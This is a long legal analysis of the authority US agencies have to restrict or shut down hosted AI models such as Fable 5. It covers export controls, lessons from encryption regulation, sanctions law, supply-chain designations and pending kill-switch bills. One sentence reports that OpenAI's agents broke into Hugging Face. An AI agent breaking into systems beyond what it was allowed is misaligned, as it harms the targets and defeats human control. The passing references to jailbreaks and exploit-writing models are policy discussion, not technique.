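Commerce's best argument begins with the conditions in BIS's own position on hosted software, which was that remote use was not an export if the user received no code and no controlled technology. BIS developed that position for services that process what the customer supplies, such as an online accounting program that rearranges the customer's own figures. Officials could reasonably say that a frontier model is different, because a customer of Fable 5 may receive working code or expertise that they did not have before.

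In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Loveless finds the government's case persuasive. Loveless argues that export controls have always covered intangible technology and exist to govern dual-use capabilities like a frontier model. If officials believe that a jailbreak could release dangerous abilities to foreigners, the cautious course is to stop the possible deemed export first and argue about the technical merits afterwards. BIS may also revise its advisory opinions, though a court could ask it to explain the change.

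This argument works best for outputs. It gives BIS grounds to say that a provider exports technology when its model writes a controlled exploit for a foreign user. It does not show that the provider exports anything when the model answers a harmless question, unless the safeguards are so poor that nobody can separate harmless answers from controlled outputs. Under the current text of the EAR, access alone is a weak basis for a licence requirement.

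Mayer Brown warns that if remote use is an export, BIS could also claim authority over many other cloud products, especially security tools that look for software flaws. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises companies that build on a restricted model to check whether foreign employees, contractors or automated agents can reach it through the companies' own software.

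Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June over the loss of Fable 5, on which it had built its platform. It argued that the order went beyond ECRA, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Lutnick withdrew the order a week later, so a court had little chance to settle the question.

### Published software and open weights

The EAR exclude published software and technology, meaning anything made available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. According to the Harvard Law Review, this exclusion gives Anthropic a plausible defence because so many people could use Fable 5. The defence looks weak for a hosted model, because Anthropic's customers could use Fable 5 but never had a copy to pass on.

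The exclusion matters far more for open weights, because once a developer has published them, anyone may send them abroad without a licence. Ordering the developer by letter to stop exporting them would therefore achieve almost nothing.

A letter sent before publication would have a better legal basis, because unpublished weights are not yet excluded from export controls and posting them would make them available for download abroad. An official who discovers a dangerous capability in an American open-weight model should therefore act before the release date, if at all. The developer would probably argue that the government was suppressing speech, as people who wrote encryption software did in the 1990s. If a Chinese developer publishes weights from China, no American company has exported anything.

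### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, the Biden administration tried to control model weights by adding them to the export control list. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually known as the AI Diffusion Rule, created ECCN 4E091 for the weights of certain advanced closed models, with a threshold of 10^26 computing operations in training. It did not cover open weights. The rule took effect on 13 January, but companies generally had until 15 May to comply, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025).

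The rule governed who could obtain model weights. It covered cloud services because a customer who uses them to train a model ends up with the weights, whereas someone who only asks a hosted model questions does not. Cloud companies had to treat a request for help training a model above the threshold as a warning sign if the customer was headquartered in certain countries.

On 13 May 2025, two days before the compliance date, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, which it said had "stifled American innovation". BIS stopped enforcing the rule but did not formally remove ECCN 4E091 until 19 November 2026, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains.

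An entry for closed weights was therefore still in the EAR when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic, but the published accounts of his letter do not mention it. Using the entry would have been awkward because he would have had to revive a rule that the administration had denounced, and that rule would have applied to every developer with a model above the threshold. The entry also covered only weights, so ordinary users could have kept prompting Fable 5. Now that the entry is gone, an official who wants to control weights has to send a letter or write a new entry.

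### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has considered closing this gap with the *Remote Access Security Act*, which would add remote access to the activities that ECRA allows Commerce to control. The bill defines remote access as a foreign person's access to an item "through a network connection, including the internet or a cloud computing service", from somewhere other than where the item is. The Secretary of Commerce must also determine that the item's use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

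This would remove most of the doubt about hosted models. A user in Seoul who prompts a model on a server in Virginia would be accessing it remotely. So would a foreign visitor in New York, because the definition depends on the distance between the person and the item, whether or not there is a border between them. Commerce would still have to show that the model is an item under ECRA, and the law would still not cover American users.

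The bill adds little protection against arbitrary use. Its only standard for a dangerous model is "serious risk". Commerce would have to tell two congressional committees about planned regulations on remote access, including the risk they address and their likely economic effects, but it would not need the committees' approval. The bill also extends Commerce's power to notify individual companies by is-informed letter. The duty to tell the committees applies to regulations and might not cover these letters, so BIS could probably restrict a hosted model privately without consulting Congress.

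The House passed H.R. 2683 on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *HR 2683 Passes in House* (2026). The bill went to the Senate Banking Committee, which already had a companion bill that Senator David McCormick introduced in December 2025. The House bill was still in that committee as of August 2026, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 2683 (119th) Passage Likelihood*.

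Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown both treat the bill as a sign that BIS lacks this power today. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because a vote in one chamber in 2026 is limited evidence of what Congress meant in 2018, and legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt about a power an agency already has. BIS's opinions on cloud services are better evidence.

### What an official could order

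An official who uses this route today could rely on some kinds of order much more than others:

| Order | Legal basis | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Require a licence to send weights abroad | Strong, if the conditions for a letter are met | This is an ordinary export |
| Keep foreign employees in the US from handling weights | Probably sound | It depends on treating weights as technology |
| Stop Chinese or Russian military-intelligence users from obtaining controlled information through a model | Fairly strong | It matches section 744.22, and the output itself is released |
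| Stop all foreign persons from using a hosted model | Doubtful | Access alone is probably not an export, and the provisions cited in June fit poorly |
| Stop Americans in the US from using a model | None | ECRA controls exports and dealings with foreign persons |
| Withdraw weights that are already public | None | Published software is outside the EAR |

Because export controls give officials no power over American users, an official cannot rely on them to switch a model off completely. The June letter did so only because Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality. A developer that could sort them would be free to keep serving Americans. If Lutnick did tell Amodei that taking the model away from everyone was "the point", a court might also ask whether he had used an export power for a domestic purpose.

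A better letter would be narrower than the one in June, naming the countries or users of concern and the controlled information the model can give them. It would also cite tests showing that the safeguards fail. If the official still thought a worldwide restriction was necessary, the letter would explain why nothing less could prevent diversion. It would set a date by which BIS would either publish a rule or let the restriction lapse.

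### What BIS has done since June

BIS has not publicly retreated from its position on models. Lutnick ended the licence requirement in a letter of 30 June. In the passage quoted by Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), he did not concede that he had lacked the power to impose it. In July Kessler told Congress that he expected more rules on frontier models. He also said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary process in the June executive order.

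The main rule since then is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (November 2026), which requires a licence for advanced chips going into certain overseas data centres. The requirement applies if the exporter knows that a data centre will supply more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centres that already do so have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

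The requirement attaches to the chips, so BIS can limit remote access without declaring that access is an export. Wiley concludes that the rule materially narrows BIS's earlier position on cloud computing but does not entirely overturn it. The method would be hard to apply to a model like Fable 5. When an American developer runs its model on chips in the United States, there is no physical export to which BIS could attach a condition.

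There appears to be no public BIS rule or guidance on when a hosted model needs a licence, and no later public letter restricting a named model. Is-informed letters are private, so BIS may have sent others that neither it nor the recipients have disclosed.

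## What the export rules on cryptography showed

Before the United States acted against Fable 5, it had used export law against widely available encryption software, which scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Encryption protects banks and ordinary people, but it also hides the messages of spies and criminals. For decades officials tried to keep strong encryption from foreigners by requiring export licences. In the 1990s three men who wanted to share encryption code sued the government.

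### Encryption as a munition

Until the 1970s, governments were almost the only users of strong cryptography. The State Department controlled it as a munition, on a list that also covered tanks and military radar. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*, America's Cold War allies applied similar restrictions through a joint committee. Even after banks and software companies began to need encryption, the department kept treating most of their encryption products as munitions.

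The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) identifies two purposes behind the export controls. The first was to slow the loss of foreign intelligence, because senior intelligence officials accepted that they would gradually lose the ability to read foreign messages. The second was to influence the industry. A company that wanted to export an encryption product had to show the government how it worked, and officials could use the licence decision to shape what the company sold.

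Exporting strong encryption generally required a separate licence for each transaction. The State Department had no deadline for deciding, and it could refuse simply because an export would be against the national interest. It did not have to consider whether foreign companies already sold something equivalent, and courts could not review its licensing decisions. The exporter also had to write the licence's limits on use and resale into its contract with the foreign customer. Banks and the foreign branches of American firms usually got their licences. Similarly, a list of trusted organisations got Mythos 5 back first in 2026.

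### The 40-bit limit

In 1992 the government and the Software Publishers Association agreed on an easier export route for mass-market software. The State Department would transfer a product to the more lenient Commerce Department if it used one of two approved ciphers, RC2 or RC4, with a 40-bit secret key. To check a product, the State Department sent the vendor test data and a random key, then compared the encrypted result with the correct one. It also capped the public keys that these products used to exchange secret keys at 512 bits. Public keys must be much longer than secret keys to give the same protection, so this limit was weak too. The National Research Council notes that the State Department published these conditions in a newsletter and could change them without public comment.

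The simplest way to break a cipher is to try every key. A 40-bit key has 2^40 possible values, or about 1.1 trillion. A 128-bit key has 2^128, about 3 × 10^26 times as many. An intelligence agency that could try every 40-bit key in one second would need about 18 hours to try every 56-bit key and about 10 billion billion years to try every 128-bit key.

The limit left foreign users exposed to many others besides American intelligence. In August 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, took eight days to find the 40-bit key protecting a message from the export version of Netscape's web browser, using about 120 workstations and a few larger machines. Netscape's American customers could get 128-bit keys. But many companies found it impractical to build separate products for home and abroad, so the limit also weakened the encryption they sold to Americans.

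### The investigation of Phil Zimmermann

Zimmermann wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that let anyone encrypt messages and files more strongly than the 40-bit rule allowed. It appeared on Usenet, an early internet discussion system, in June 1991. The Independent reported that a friend of his had put it online. In 1993, federal prosecutors began investigating Zimmermann for exporting a munition without a licence, a crime punishable by more than four years in prison.

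The government never charged Zimmermann, and no court ruled on whether posting a program online was an export. According to the IEEE's *Case Closed on Zimmermann PGP Investigation* (1996), prosecutors consulted the Justice Department and other administration officials, then dropped the case on 11 January 1996 without giving a reason. William Keane, the prosecutor in charge, cautioned in a newspaper against concluding that "the Internet is now free for export", a remark that McCullagh (1996) passed on to a mailing list.

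The rules therefore still applied to everyone. By then PGP had spread around the world, and punishing its author would not have recalled any copies. But the investigation could still frighten others. Peter Junger, a law professor who later sued over the rules, declared in another case that fear of breaking them had led him to censor his own publications.

### Karn and the floppy disk

In 1994 the engineer Philip Karn asked the State Department whether he could export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier that prints the human-readable source code of several strong ciphers. The department said its export controls did not cover the book. Karn then asked about a floppy disk containing the same code, and the department classified the disk as a munition. According to the EFF's *Legal Cases*, the department explained that each program on the disk was in its own file and a user could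 easily turn it into working software.

Karn sued and lost. In *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996), a federal district court in Washington held that Congress had barred courts from reviewing the classification. The court could still consider his free-speech claim, and it assumed for the sake of argument that source code was speech. But it found that the government was regulating the disk for what it could do, not for any idea it expressed. Such a rule is lawful if it serves an important public interest and restricts speech no more than necessary.

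Karn argued that the restriction served no purpose, because foreigners could already get the same code from the internet. The judge declined to consider this, writing, "The Court will not scrutinize the President's foreign policy decision." A judge who took the same view in 2026 would not have asked whether Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws as Fable 5, which was central to Anthropic's case.

### Bernstein and prior restraint

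Daniel Bernstein had more success. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, he devised an encryption method called Snuffle and asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish it. The department said he did, at first even for the academic paper. He sued in 1995 and won repeatedly in the district court.

The government appealed, and a Ninth Circuit panel ruled for Bernstein by two votes to one in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999). The majority found that cryptographers use source code to express ideas precisely, as mathematicians use equations. It therefore held that the licensing rules were a prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get official permission before speaking. US courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional, though strict procedural safeguards can make them lawful.

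The export rules lacked those safeguards in three ways:

- Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export inconsistent with national security or foreign policy, a standard the majority called "little better than no constraint at all".
- They had 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the President, who had no deadline.
- An applicant who lost could not go to court.

The government might have tried to justify the restraint by proving that publication would cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage to the country, but it did not make that argument. The majority's ruling was also narrow, since it did not hold that all software is expressive and gave no opinion on object code, the form that computers run.

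Judge Thomas Nelson, dissenting, thought source code was mainly a tool. He reasoned that most people who download an encryption program want to keep their messages secret and have no interest in reading the code. He would have let Bernstein challenge how officials had applied the rules to his work, but not the rules as a whole.

The court withdrew the panel's opinion in September 1999, less than five months after issuing it, so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case. Before they did, the government relaxed the rules and the case went back to the district court. At a hearing in 2002, a government lawyer promised not to enforce several of the remaining requirements, and the judge then dismissed the suit without ruling on them (Bernstein, 2003, *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold*). After eight years of litigation, Bernstein was free to publish, but the case left no appellate precedent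 for anyone else to use.

### Junger and the law that remains

Junger wanted to post encryption programs on his website to teach students about computers and the law. In 1997 the Commerce Department, which by then ran the export controls, told him that they covered four of his five programs. He could export a printed chapter of his textbook that contained encryption code, but an electronic copy might need a licence. He challenged the rules instead of applying for one.

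In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It added that a program's function still matters when a court decides how far the government may regulate it, and that national security can outweigh free speech. But the government has to show that the harm is "real, not merely conjectural" and that the restriction would materially reduce it. This standard is much closer to the test of capability gain than the Karn ruling was, because it depends on what a restriction would prevent. The court sent the case back for reconsideration under the relaxed rules, without deciding whether the controls were lawful.

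Of the three suits, only Junger's left an appellate ruling in force. That ruling binds federal courts in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee. Anthropic and OpenAI are based in California, which is in the Ninth Circuit, where the Bernstein opinion no longer counts as precedent.

A later case dealt with a single program, DeCSS, which unlocked copy-protected DVDs. In 2001 a federal appeals court in New York agreed that code is speech but upheld an injunction against posting DeCSS because the injunction targeted what the program did. An order to take down a program can therefore stand even when its code is protected as speech.

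In an AI dispute, these rulings would be most helpful to a researcher who publishes a paper or training code, or who describes a jailbreak in words, because that researcher is in much the same position as Bernstein. A developer that publishes weights has a harder case, because weights resemble object code, on which the Ninth Circuit gave no opinion.

### The retreat from 1996 to 2000

In late 1996, President Clinton moved control of commercial encryption exports from the State Department to the Commerce Department. This changed less than it appeared to, because Commerce did not have to consider whether foreign products were available, as it did for other goods, and the Justice Department gained a vote on encryption exports. Companies could sell 56-bit products abroad if they promised to add "key recovery" within two years, meaning that an outside party would hold a spare key that investigators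 could obtain. The government was using export licences to get companies to adopt this design, which few customers wanted to buy.

The administration faced pressure from several sources to relax the controls. The National Research Council had already recommended making 56-bit products easy to export and raising that limit as technology improved, Tech Monitor reported. A bill to remove most of the controls gathered 258 co-sponsors in the House, a majority of its members. The administration dropped the key-recovery condition for 56-bit products in 1998. In September 1999, four months after the Bernstein ruling, it announced that companies could export encryption of any strength to most private customers after a technical review.

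The new rules took effect in January 2000 and also freed most publicly available source code. Karn let his case lapse, writing in *The Applied Cryptography Case* that "for all practical purposes I got everything I wanted". The government had avoided a final judgment on the old system by abandoning it, much as Lutnick withdrew his letter on Fable 5 a week after a customer sued. The people affected got relief in both cases, but the limits of the government's power stayed unclear.

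Encryption is still on the Commerce Department's control list, but most exports need no individual licence. Companies classify ordinary products themselves and send the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) an annual report on some of them. For more sensitive products, such as cryptographic libraries and equipment for large networks, they submit a classification request and can usually start selling to private customers 30 days later. Sales to some foreign government customers and to all embargoed countries still require a licence. Since 2021, people who publish encryption source code have had to notify BIS and the NSA only if it uses non-standard cryptography.

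### FREAK and Logjam

Many servers still accepted weak, export-grade encryption 15 years after the government stopped requiring it. When a browser connects to a secure website, software on both sides first selects an encryption method from a list. In the 1990s, engineers included export-grade methods in that list so that foreign browsers could connect to American websites.

In March 2015 researchers disclosed a flaw called FREAK. An attacker who controlled part of the network between a user and a website could trick the website into offering a 512-bit export key, and a bug in several major browsers made them accept the key. The attacker could then break the key within hours, using about $100 of rented computing power, and read or change the traffic. At first, more than a third of web servers with browser-trusted certificates were vulnerable, as was the NSA's public website.

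Logjam, disclosed two months later, was a similar attack on another way of exchanging keys. It exploited a weakness in the protocol itself, so it affected every major browser. Many servers used the same 512-bit number, and after about a week of preparation an attacker could break individual connections in minutes. About 8% of the million most popular websites were vulnerable.

The 512-bit keys in both attacks date from the export limits of the early 1990s. Officials meant those limits to weaken the encryption that foreigners used, but the limits also weakened Americans' connections.

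### Controls on intrusion software

Governments later tried to control software used for hacking, which is closer to the concern about Fable 5. In December 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 countries that coordinate their export controls, added an entry on "intrusion software" to stop companies from selling spyware to repressive governments. The entry covers products specially designed to create, deliver or control intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not the intrusion software itself.

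That last part alarmed security researchers. To get a flaw fixed, a researcher often has to show the software's maker how an attacker could exploit it, and that explanation can also count as technology for developing intrusion software. The version BIS proposed in May 2015 would have required a licence for exports to every country except Canada, and BIS would by default have refused licences for products that could exploit unknown flaws. A researcher in Texas might have needed a licence to explain a flaw to a company in Germany.

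BIS received almost 300 comments, many of them objections from security companies and researchers, and did not adopt the proposal. The United States went back to its Wassenaar partners, and its technical advisers included Katie Moussouris, who later read Amazon's report on Fable 5. In 2017 the Wassenaar members exempted the sharing of technology to disclose flaws or respond to attacks. BIS issued a narrower rule in October 2021, nearly eight years after the original entry. It lets companies export most of these products without a licence, but still generally requires one for government customers in countries such as China and Russia.

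The 2015 proposal failed because BIS had described a technique that both attackers and defenders use. The final rule works better because it also depends on who receives the information and why. Officials could likewise base limits on a model's cyber abilities on who is using it and why, for example by exempting verified defenders. The intrusion-software entry probably does not cover a general-purpose model, because such a model is not specially designed to produce intrusion software.

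### Whether the encryption controls worked

The case that the export rules worked rests on a modest aim, which was to delay the spread of strong encryption. From 1992 until the late 1990s, most foreigners who bought ordinary American software got encryption that the NSA could probably break. Few people change a product's default settings, so weak default encryption can keep many messages readable even when better programs are free. The judge in Karn's case also said that without the controls, foreign intelligence targets would have had more encryption products to choose from. The benefit is hard for outsiders to measure because how much the agencies learned in those years is secret.

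Critics answer that the controls failed against the people they most needed to stop. A terrorist group or a foreign ministry could download PGP or buy encryption from a foreign supplier. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries. Honest customers had weaker protection, and American companies lost sales.

Each view is probably right about a different group of users. The controls slowed the spread of strong encryption to people who used whatever came with their software, but did little to stop anyone who went looking for it. A delay like this is useful if a government uses the time well. This was roughly the reasoning of the official who told Axios that Fable 5 had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own systems.

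One informal arrangement caused much less trouble. In 1980, after several clashes over conference talks and patents, academic cryptographers began sending papers to the NSA for voluntary review before publication. The National Research Council found that by 1996 the agency had requested only a few changes, with no apparent lasting harm to research. Scientists who disagreed with the changes could still publish. The NSA's 2026 request that companies pause some cryptography research goes considerably further because it stops the research itself.

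### How far the comparison fits a hosted model

Once people have copied it, an encryption program is much more like an open-weight model than a hosted one.

| | Encryption program | Open-weight model | Hosted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds copies | Anyone who downloaded it | Anyone who downloaded it | The developer and its cloud partners |
| What the developer can see | Nothing | Nothing, if users run it themselves | Requests and accounts |
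| How a correction reaches users | Each user has to install it | Each user has to install it | The developer changes its servers |
| Whether an order can end access | No | No | Yes, within hours |

The government could not have recalled PGP, but it got Fable 5 offline in an evening. The failure of the encryption controls is therefore weak evidence that an order against a hosted model would fail, but much stronger evidence that an attempt to withdraw published weights would.

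Hosting also gives officials milder options. The State Department had to decide in advance who could have an encryption product, because nobody could watch how the buyer used it. A model's provider can look for signs of abuse and close one account, or add a filter for everyone, as Anthropic did in June. A filter on a server is less likely to cause a problem like FREAK, because the developer can remove it everywhere once it's no longer needed.

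The same control makes a mistaken order more damaging in the short run. Refusing an export licence in the 1990s stopped new sales, but existing customers still had working software. Users of Fable 5, by contrast, lost access in the middle of their work.

Foreign substitutes weaken both kinds of control. James Lewis, writing for CEPA, argues that misapplied export controls spur foreign competition, and that customers in Europe and Asia are already looking for suppliers less likely to cut them off. He thinks open models are attractive partly because no government can suddenly ban their use. But the substitutes for Fable 5 were less complete than those for American encryption. A foreign programmer in the 1990s could implement a published cipher at full strength, whereas a developer today needs a lot of computing power to match a frontier model. The lag that UK AISI measured in open models suggests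 that withdrawing a hosted model can delay access to comparable capabilities, but for less time than the encryption controls did.

The harm that export rules did to defenders is the problem most directly relevant to restricting AI models. Encryption is mainly a defensive tool, so officials who restricted it left honest people less protected in order to keep reading adversaries' messages. A model that finds software flaws can also be used to attack, which gives a government a stronger reason to restrict it. But defenders who lose access still have systems to protect, and some attackers will have found another model.

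## Other US powers, existing and proposed

Export control law gives officials no power over American users, and it may not cover hosted models. Other federal laws give the government broader power to intervene in a company's business, but Congress wrote none of them to withdraw a dangerous AI model from the public. Since July 2026, members of Congress have proposed several bills for that purpose.

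### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 is the basis for most American sanctions. Once the President declares a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes wholly or largely from abroad, the act allows him or her to block dealings in any property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) administers most sanctions. According to the Harvard Law Review, its sanctions on Russia already cover certain cloud-based services, so the government would not have to argue that using a hosted model is an export. An order could take effect at once, even if the model had been on sale for months.

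IEEPA does not let the President stop an American company from serving Americans. Its Berman Amendment also exempts "informational materials" such as books, films and news feeds in any format. When President Trump tried to ban the Chinese-owned video app TikTok in 2020, federal judges in Washington and Philadelphia blocked him, partly because of this exemption. The exemption arguably covers a model's answers too, as Legion LegalTech argued when it sued over the loss of Fable 5.

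The government can reasonably reply that OFAC applies the exemption only to materials that already exist, while a model writes its answer after the customer asks. Working attack code is also very different from the books and films that Congress had in mind. IEEPA is therefore a fairly strong basis for cutting off particular foreign customers, such as a Chinese military contractor, but a risky one for a worldwide ban like the one in June.

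### Rules on foreign technology

In 2019 Trump used IEEPA to declare an emergency over foreign adversaries' exploitation of American information technology. The declaration, Executive Order 13873, lets the Commerce Secretary prohibit transactions in technology from companies that an adversary owns, controls or can direct, if they pose an unacceptable risk to the United States.

The Commerce Department can use this power to remove a product that the public already uses. In June 2024 it banned the Russian company Kaspersky from selling its antivirus software to Americans, and from late September it barred updates to existing copies. The department could try the same against a hosted model from a Chinese developer such as Moonshot AI. The rules normally give the company 30 days to respond to an initial decision, so the power suits a lasting concern better than an emergency. It would also do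 little about open weights that Americans had already downloaded.

The order is a poor fit for an American model. The Harvard Law Review notes that the order is meant to control imports, and that agencies have to identify a foreign adversary. Anthropic is an American company, and the concern in June was about who might use its models abroad.

### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

Separate supply-chain laws govern what the government buys. The Pentagon used two of them against Anthropic in early 2026, after a dispute over military use of its model Claude. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Sues US Government Over Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) reports that the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The company said these limits reflected what it knew about Claude's risks, including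 that the model can make mistakes.

On 27 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon to bar its contractors, and the companies they work with, from doing any business with Anthropic. He gave Anthropic six months to hand its work over to another provider. Trump told federal agencies the same day to stop using Claude. The following week the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label officials typically reserve for companies from adversary countries. Meanwhile, OpenAI agreed to supply models for the Pentagon's classified network.

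The two statutes differ in scope:

- **10 U.S.C. 3252** lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from contracts for sensitive military systems if "an adversary" might sabotage or subvert them.
- **41 U.S.C. 4713** lets federal agencies exclude a supplier from their technology purchases, and covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person".

Anthropic challenged the government's actions in two courts. In San Francisco, it argued that the government was punishing it for protected speech and that the designation put hundreds of millions of dollars of business at risk. Dozens of researchers from OpenAI and Google supported Anthropic in a letter to the court. In the federal appeals court in Washington, which hears challenges under the government-wide statute, Anthropic argued that the Pentagon had exceeded its authority.

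In August the California court found that the designation under the military statute was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, but on 25 September the appeals court upheld the government-wide designation by two votes to one. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported. The ruling still stood in mid-November.

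The majority's reasoning could apply to many other companies, because any developer that hosts a model can change how it behaves. The government can answer that Anthropic had already shown it was willing to limit the military's use of Claude. But under that argument, any supplier with a usage policy would be a potential security risk.

Neither statute lets the Pentagon withdraw a model from the public. They limit what the government buys and what contractors may supply to it. Consumer demand for Claude rose after the designation, Bloomberg reported, and three months later Anthropic was free to put Fable 5 on sale. Hegseth's order of 27 February went beyond purchasing. Enforced literally, it might have cut Anthropic off from cloud companies that run its models and also work for the Pentagon. That would have come close to a withdrawal, but the purchasing statutes don't appear to authorise it.

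### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the President direct private industry for national defence. The government can require a company to fill federal orders before others, and can allocate "materials, services, and facilities". The President need only judge that the measure is necessary or appropriate for defence, and does not need evidence that a product is dangerous.

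The act limits control over the civilian market, which would make it hard for an official to argue that allocating a service includes reserving a model for approved customers when the public already uses it. The President must find that a material is scarce, critical and essential to defence, and that the government cannot meet its defence needs without seriously disrupting normal supply. A hosted model is not scarce in this sense. Congress also wrote the act to get supplies to the military, whereas the aim here would be to keep a model from the public.

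The government has so far treated the Defense Production Act mainly as a way to get information or concessions from AI developers. In October 2023 President Biden used it to make companies report on models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and share their safety test results. Trump revoked that order in January 2025. In February 2026 Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, said publicly that the Pentagon had threatened to use the act to make the company drop its limits on military use. He said this was hard to reconcile with calling Anthropic a security risk.

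The reporting power could help officials check whether a model has a dangerous capability, because it might reveal test results that the developer has not shared. However, many of the act's powers lapse unless Congress renews them.

### Consumer protection law

Unlike most of these powers, consumer protection law applies directly to products that Americans use. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can stop deceptive practices, such as a developer's false claims about its safeguards. It can also stop unfair practices, which are those likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid and that the benefits do not outweigh.

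The FTC has already removed AI systems from use. In 2021 it made the photo app Everalbum delete face-recognition models trained on users' pictures. In 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed to a five-year ban on using facial recognition for surveillance. A company can also be responsible for what its customers do. In *FTC v. Neovi* (2010), the Ninth Circuit ruled against a website that created cheques without properly verifying who owned the accounts, which made it useful to fraudsters.

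The FTC could argue by analogy that it is unfair to sell a model that criminals can easily use to rob people. The developer would reply that the model's benefits, including its value to defenders, outweigh the harm. The law fits the concern in June less well, because foreign spies using a model is not an ordinary consumer injury. Enforcement is also slow, because the FTC normally has to win a case before its own judge or persuade a federal court to grant a temporary order while that case proceeds.

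### The suit to stop frontier development

Private groups can bring similar claims under state law. On 12 November 2026 several nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the nonprofits relied on California's laws against unfair business practices and cited company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

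Those warnings are useful evidence because the companies can hardly disown them. But a general warning about future AI does not prove that a particular company is acting unfairly now. The plaintiffs may also have to show that they themselves lost money or property. California's Supreme Court made this easier in 2023, when it held that an organisation can count staff time diverted to countering an unfair practice as such a loss. A judge might still think that legislators should decide whether to halt a whole field of technology.

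The suit is about developing new models, so winning it would not necessarily take any existing model off the market. A court would probably find it easier to stop a single product whose dangers independent testers had reproduced.

Public Citizen has also pressed for legislation. In September it signed a letter to Senate leaders that called for mandatory independent evaluations and binding safety standards written by the government (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026).

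### The bills in Congress

Several members of Congress proposed new powers in July 2026, the month that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems, according to Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). The bill would also let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) notes that Senator Mark Warner introduced a separate bill on testing models before deployment.

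Senate negotiators then worked on a broader bill that would give AI companies a legal duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. By October, a deal on a reported Senate bill from John Thune and Amy Klobuchar still appeared far off, according to Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*.

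Four other proposals have more detailed or more far-reaching powers to block a model:

- **The FRONTIER Act.** Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced it on 23 July with sponsors from both parties. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Trahan has since released a revised version without Obernolte as a sponsor.
- **The MONITOR Act.** Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, announced it on 3 December.
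- **The SAFE AI Act.** Two Democrats and one Republican in the House published an outline on 19 November, followed by a discussion draft.
- **Anthropic's draft.** The company had been circulating it in Congress before Politico published it on 16 October.

None of these is law. Any bill not passed before the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

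The table below uses the July text of the FRONTIER Act. The entries for MONITOR and SAFE are based on *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), and those for Anthropic's draft are based on *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, 2026).

| Proposal | What triggers a block | Who decides | Standard of proof | Role of the courts | Start |
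|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | An "imminent catastrophic risk" | Commerce Secretary | A preliminary determination, then a written finding | Review after a final order; constitutional claims at any time | No delay for emergency orders |
| MONITOR Act | Lack of approval before release | New regulator in the Commerce Department, with independent verifiers | The developer has to obtain approval | Ordinary review of agency decisions, unless the bill limits it | Not reported |
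| SAFE AI Act | Unacceptable danger before release; "serious and immediate danger" for emergency orders | Commerce Secretary, with government evaluators | Government safety standards | Ordinary review of agency decisions, unless the bill limits it | Emergency orders almost at once; most other measures after 18 months |
| Anthropic's draft | An imminent catastrophic risk | A court, at the government's request | The government proves the risk to the court | The court decides before any block | Not reported |

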